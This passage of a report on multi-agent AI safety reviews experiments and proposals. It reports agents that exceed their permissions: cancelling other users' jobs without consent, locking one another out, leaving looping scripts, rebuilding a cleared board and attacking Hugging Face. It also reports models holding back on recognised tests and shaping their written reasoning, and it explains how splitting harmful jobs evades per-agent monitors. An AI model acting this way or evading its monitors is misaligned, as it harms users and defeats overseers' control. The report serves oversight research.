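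The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to miss more cases than the instructions allowed or exceed the cost limit.

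Teams missed more cases than single agents, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for two older or cheaper models. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and was 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one copy, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

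The likely cause is that each programmer looked after its own part. With Mythos Preview, teams ran the finished program on real records less often than single agents did, noticed missed cases less often, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help when other people are present. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though this figure may be slightly high because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

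Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing the work, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. With these changes, teams matched the single agent on the sepsis task. They came close on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where they still trailed by eight points.

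In this experiment, a higher safety score also means higher costs, and a hospital might not want the single agent's balance between the two. But dividing the work changed a life-and-death decision without anyone asking for the change, which is worrying.

### When every user has an agent

Agents increasingly meet other people's agents, for example when several colleagues each have one working on the same code. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The table shows how close Opus 5 came to the best possible result in three of those settings when the agents in a team could message each other.

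| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget of tokens | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value, in teams of four and eight |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the release manager's priorities |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions for booking urgent patients |

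With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an overseer who looked only at the group's total score would reward agents for overriding other people's wishes.

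At the clinic, the new instructions raised the Opus 5 team to 95%, well above the single agent. The comparison is biased in the team's favor because the single agent didn't have the new instructions.

In the fourth setting, people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team. Teams failed mostly because the agent that placed the order hadn't read the request. That agent was sent the request in at least 94% of cases but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

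Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with various fixes. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% for retrying alone. Letting only a lead agent place the order rescued 47%, about the same as retrying. A lead helps when somebody has to set priorities, but it can't act on a message it hasn't read. Operators will have to identify the type of failure before choosing a remedy.

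### Safeguards for a swarm

The table matches five safeguards with the failures they address. The last column is a rough judgement of the evidence.

| Safeguard | Failures it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole team | Collusion, neglected safety, conflict | Good: such tests found all three |
| A separate identity and narrow permissions for each agent | Sabotage, impersonation, cancelling others' work | Indirect |
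| Records of messages and shared memory | Harmful jobs split into harmless parts, unread warnings | Some: forced reading helped with group orders |
| Limits on spending, requests and the number of agents | Flooded systems, runaway costs | Indirect |
| A way to stop every copy | Many copies misbehaving at once | Little |

Testing a team takes much more compute than testing one copy. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Testers also have to organise the team the way the operator plans to, because a new manager or message channel can change the result.

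Identities and permissions limit what any one agent can do to the others. In the conflict experiment, agents had enough access to a shared machine to lock one another out. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the damage, even if the agents' judgment had been no better. Separate identities also show which agent took each action. Anderson describes a security test in which copies of Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other copies had created, which would make it harder to tell which copy was responsible.

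Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides deployment risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training mainly reduces the likelihood, while restricting permissions reduces the damage. Reducing the damage matters more in a swarm because a failure that is rare for one agent becomes common among thousands.

A monitor needs to read the agents' records together to recognise a harmful job that has been divided among them. Anderson cites research by Makins and others in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch such jobs.

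Limits on spending and requests are common in computing, and a cap on requests per agent would have stopped the flood of 2.4 million requests. Capping the number of agents also limits how many can fail together, but it slows the work.

Stopping a swarm is harder than closing a program. Some agents in the conflict experiment left behind scripts that kept running in a loop. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. Anderson also cites a theoretical result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each member does. An off switch therefore has to cut off the agents' access to the model, disable their accounts and stop any programs they have started.

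### The layers around 1,000 agents

Anthropic's run of 1,000 agents on Fermat's Last Theorem combined several of these safeguards. Martin and his colleagues start from the view that no single layer of defence can contain a team of agents. When one of the 999 helpers wanted to run a command, this is roughly what happened:

1. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked the command before it ran. It checked every edit to a file in the same way.
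2. The command ran in the agent's own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access.
3. Anything the agent sent out went through a single gateway, which carried its calls to the Claude model and its requests to the shared code repository and database.
4. If the agent submitted a finished proof, a grader checked it.
5. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

The agents shared their work only through the repository and the database, so operators could look there for what the agents told one another. Operators could also have stopped the swarm by closing the gateway. An agent can't decide on its next step without calling the model through it, so this would have halted all 1,000 agents and cut off any programs they had left running.

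The layers matter because each one misses some problems. The news site Forkast reports error rates for a classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of overeager ones, in which the agent did more than it should.

Suppose a classifier with those error rates checked the commands of 1,000 agents that ran 1,000 commands each, and one command in 10,000 was overeager. It would stop 83 of the 100 overeager commands, miss 17, and interrupt harmless work about 4,000 times. If a single agent ran 1,000 commands, the chance of the classifier missing any overeager command would be less than 2%. The classifier is therefore nearly sufficient for one agent, but a swarm clearly also needs the sandbox to contain the 17 commands it would miss.

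People can't replace the classifier at this scale. Forkast also reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests for permission, probably without reading many of them carefully. If 1,000 agents each asked for permission once an hour, somebody would have to answer a request about every four seconds. Sandboxes help too, because an agent that can't do much harm doesn't need to ask as often. In Claude Code, sandboxes reduced the requests by 84%.

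The Fermat run shows that a large swarm can do difficult work inside tight limits. But it was easy to contain because all the agents worked for one operator towards one goal, a computer could check the result, and none of the agents needed the internet. A swarm doing market research has to read websites, so its operator would have to give up the strongest layer of containment, the block on internet access, or replace it with a list of permitted sites.

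### Proposals that are still waiting for a test

Many of these ideas came before the experiments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided group failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people want competition. Researchers have now produced all three with current models.

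Hammond and colleagues asked developers to test groups of agents for dangerous abilities and to publish new kinds of documentation. They also called for secure ways for agents to interact, and for rules on who is liable when no single system caused the harm. Developers have been slow to respond. Anderson found only a few group tests in their safety documents: a simulated market of competing businesses and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

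*Distributional AGI Safety*, which argues that general intelligence could first appear in a group, proposes controlled markets for agents, wholly or partly separated from the real economy. Agents would have lasting identities and reputations, auditors could inspect their transactions, and "circuit breakers" would halt trading if something went wrong. Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, but that record is weak evidence of how they would work on agents that can write new programs and move their work elsewhere.

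In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, considers the more manageable case where one organisation controls all the agents. It lists six ways such groups fail, including conformity and the shared weaknesses of similar models. It recommends testing in stages, first in simulations and then in small trials, before full use. Anthropic's experiments support the list of failures. It is harder to say whether staged testing catches these failures in time, because nobody has compared organisations that use it with those that don't.

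The evidence is best for modest measures: giving one agent responsibility for safety, stating priorities, and making agents read their messages. All of it comes from simulations with a few dozen agents or fewer. Reputation systems and liability rules are meant for much larger groups with many owners, and there is almost no experimental evidence for them in such groups.

### Watching one strong system

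The swarm that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work. A single strong agent produces much less to read. A person could read its record of a day's work, but might not understand it. If the agent has invented a new way to attack a network or a new step in a proof, a reviewer may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a harmful one.

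Ability tests before release are therefore more informative about a single system. When one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network in every completed run, the institute learned directly what one copy could do. The same kind of test shows only the minimum a swarm can do. It can also understate a single system's ability if the model recognises the test and holds back.

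Researchers also study models' internals, looking for patterns of network activity that accompany, for example, deception. All copies in a swarm share the same weights, so a detector that works on one copy should work on a million. But it can detect only what is present in some individual copy. In the sepsis teams, the finished program could miss patients without any programmer having a bad intention. Similarly, a harmful job split into innocent parts may leave no trace in any of the agents that carry it out.

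The most convenient way to monitor a single strong system has been to read its written reasoning, since many models work through a problem in words before they act. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that this reasoning is becoming less informative. Models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute found that other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading it.

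Overseers can see more of a swarm's planning than a single system's, at least for now, because the swarm's members can't directly access one another's reasoning and have to put some of their plans into messages or shared files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages and files for investigators to read. Anderson expects this advantage to shrink, because training that rewards short messages may produce ones that people can't interpret. Agents can also coordinate without messages, as the ones that matched prices through a public list did.

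### Can many weaker models supervise a stronger one?

If people can't judge a strong model's work, they could use weaker but more trusted models to check it. The choice is again between many weaker copies and one stronger model, but now for checking work.

Weaker models can supervise a stronger one best when checking the work is easier than doing it. A weak model can run a proof checker as well as a strong one can, and the strong model can't change the result by being persuasive. Supervision is much harder when the weaker model has to understand the work to check it. A large program with a hidden flaw may look correct to every copy of the weaker model, so even a thousand copies could all approve it.

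Suppose ten monitors each spot half of all harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one harmful action in 1,024. But if a third of harmful actions are too subtle for any of them, the ten together can't catch more than two-thirds, and adding more monitors like them won't raise that limit. Adding monitors also increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and these mistakes are independent, at least one of the ten will flag nearly 10% of them.

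Using different models as monitors reduces the overlap between their mistakes and the swarm's, though perhaps by less each year. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Correlated errors therefore weaken supervision as well as voting.

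Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family for this reason. Copies of the same model may also be more inclined to favour one another. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much consideration five models showed for other AI systems, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more towards models in their own family than towards others. This is a reason to avoid making a model the only judge of its own copies, although showing consideration for another model isn't the same as covering up for it.

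A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one during training by marking its answers. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the marks were meant to reward, rather than copy the weaker model's mistakes, and so outperform it. Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more when the two models were less alike, presumably because they had learned different things.

Using many agents may itself lead to progress on this problem. Anthropic built agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. This shows that agents can do some of this research, but not that a weak supervisor would notice a strong model trying to deceive it.

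### Rules that count training

Most legal rules for advanced AI depend on how a developer made a model, and hardly at all on how many copies are running. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later rounds of training. Both laws measure the calculations used to train one model, so a model just below the threshold stays below it whether its owner runs one copy or a million.

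The laws do take some account of how models are used. European regulators can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and may consider its number of users, among other things. California requires large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which could cover a swarm inside a laboratory. But no particular number of agents triggers these duties.

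OpenAI's recent proposal wouldn't change this. In November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity.

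A limit on perplexity could slow the growth of ability in each copy, but it would not restrict the size of swarms. Perplexity depends on the weights, so a million copies have the same perplexity as one. Ten thousand agents could solve a problem that defeats a single agent, with no change in perplexity. A developer could also keep several different models within the limit and average their predictions, which usually lowers perplexity.

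Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December with his company's own figures and an offer to work together. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to manipulate, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. These objections, too, are about measuring a single model. Addressing them would produce a better limit on ability, but the number of copies would still need a separate rule.

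### Should rules count inference compute?

Inference compute is the obvious candidate for oversight of a swarm. Repeated attempts, votes and teams all improve results by using more of it, so a rule that counts only training compute misses part of what an operator can do. Inference compute also depends on chips and electricity, which are easier to find than a file of weights. A rule that counts it would also cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a huge scale, while a rule aimed at developers might not.

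It is hard to decide where to set the threshold. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per token for each weight it uses. Ergo uses 55 billion weights at a time, so it needs about 110 billion calculations per token. The Navier–Stokes swarm wrote 130 billion tokens, which would have taken about 1.4 × 10²² calculations if its model had been the size of Ergo. That is about one seven-thousandth of California's training threshold. Even if the model used ten times as many weights and read 100 tokens for every one it wrote, the total would be about a seventh of that threshold.

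A much lower limit would catch the swarm, but also many ordinary businesses. About 90 copies of Ergo answering customers' questions about parcels, each writing 400 tokens a second without a break, would pass 10²² calculations in a month. A cloud company can't use total computation to tell a swarm with one goal from thousands of unrelated conversations, so it would have to look at its customers' work. An operator who wanted to avoid the rule could also divide a swarm among several cloud companies.

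Timing is also a problem. A law can require tests before a model's release because training has finished by then, but inference adds up after release, so a swarm may have done its damage before anybody has counted its computation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took only a few days.

These objections rule out a simple limit on inference compute, but a narrower rule could avoid most of them. Regulators could require developers and large customers to report any run in which more than a set number of agents work towards one goal with access to the internet or to other people's systems, and to test such a team first. The person who starts a swarm knows its goal and size, so nobody would have to infer them from electricity use. Dishonest operators wouldn't report, but their compute use might still give a cloud company reason to ask questions. A reporting rule would be more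 effective with the laboratories and large companies that run the biggest swarms today, which already keep most of the necessary records.
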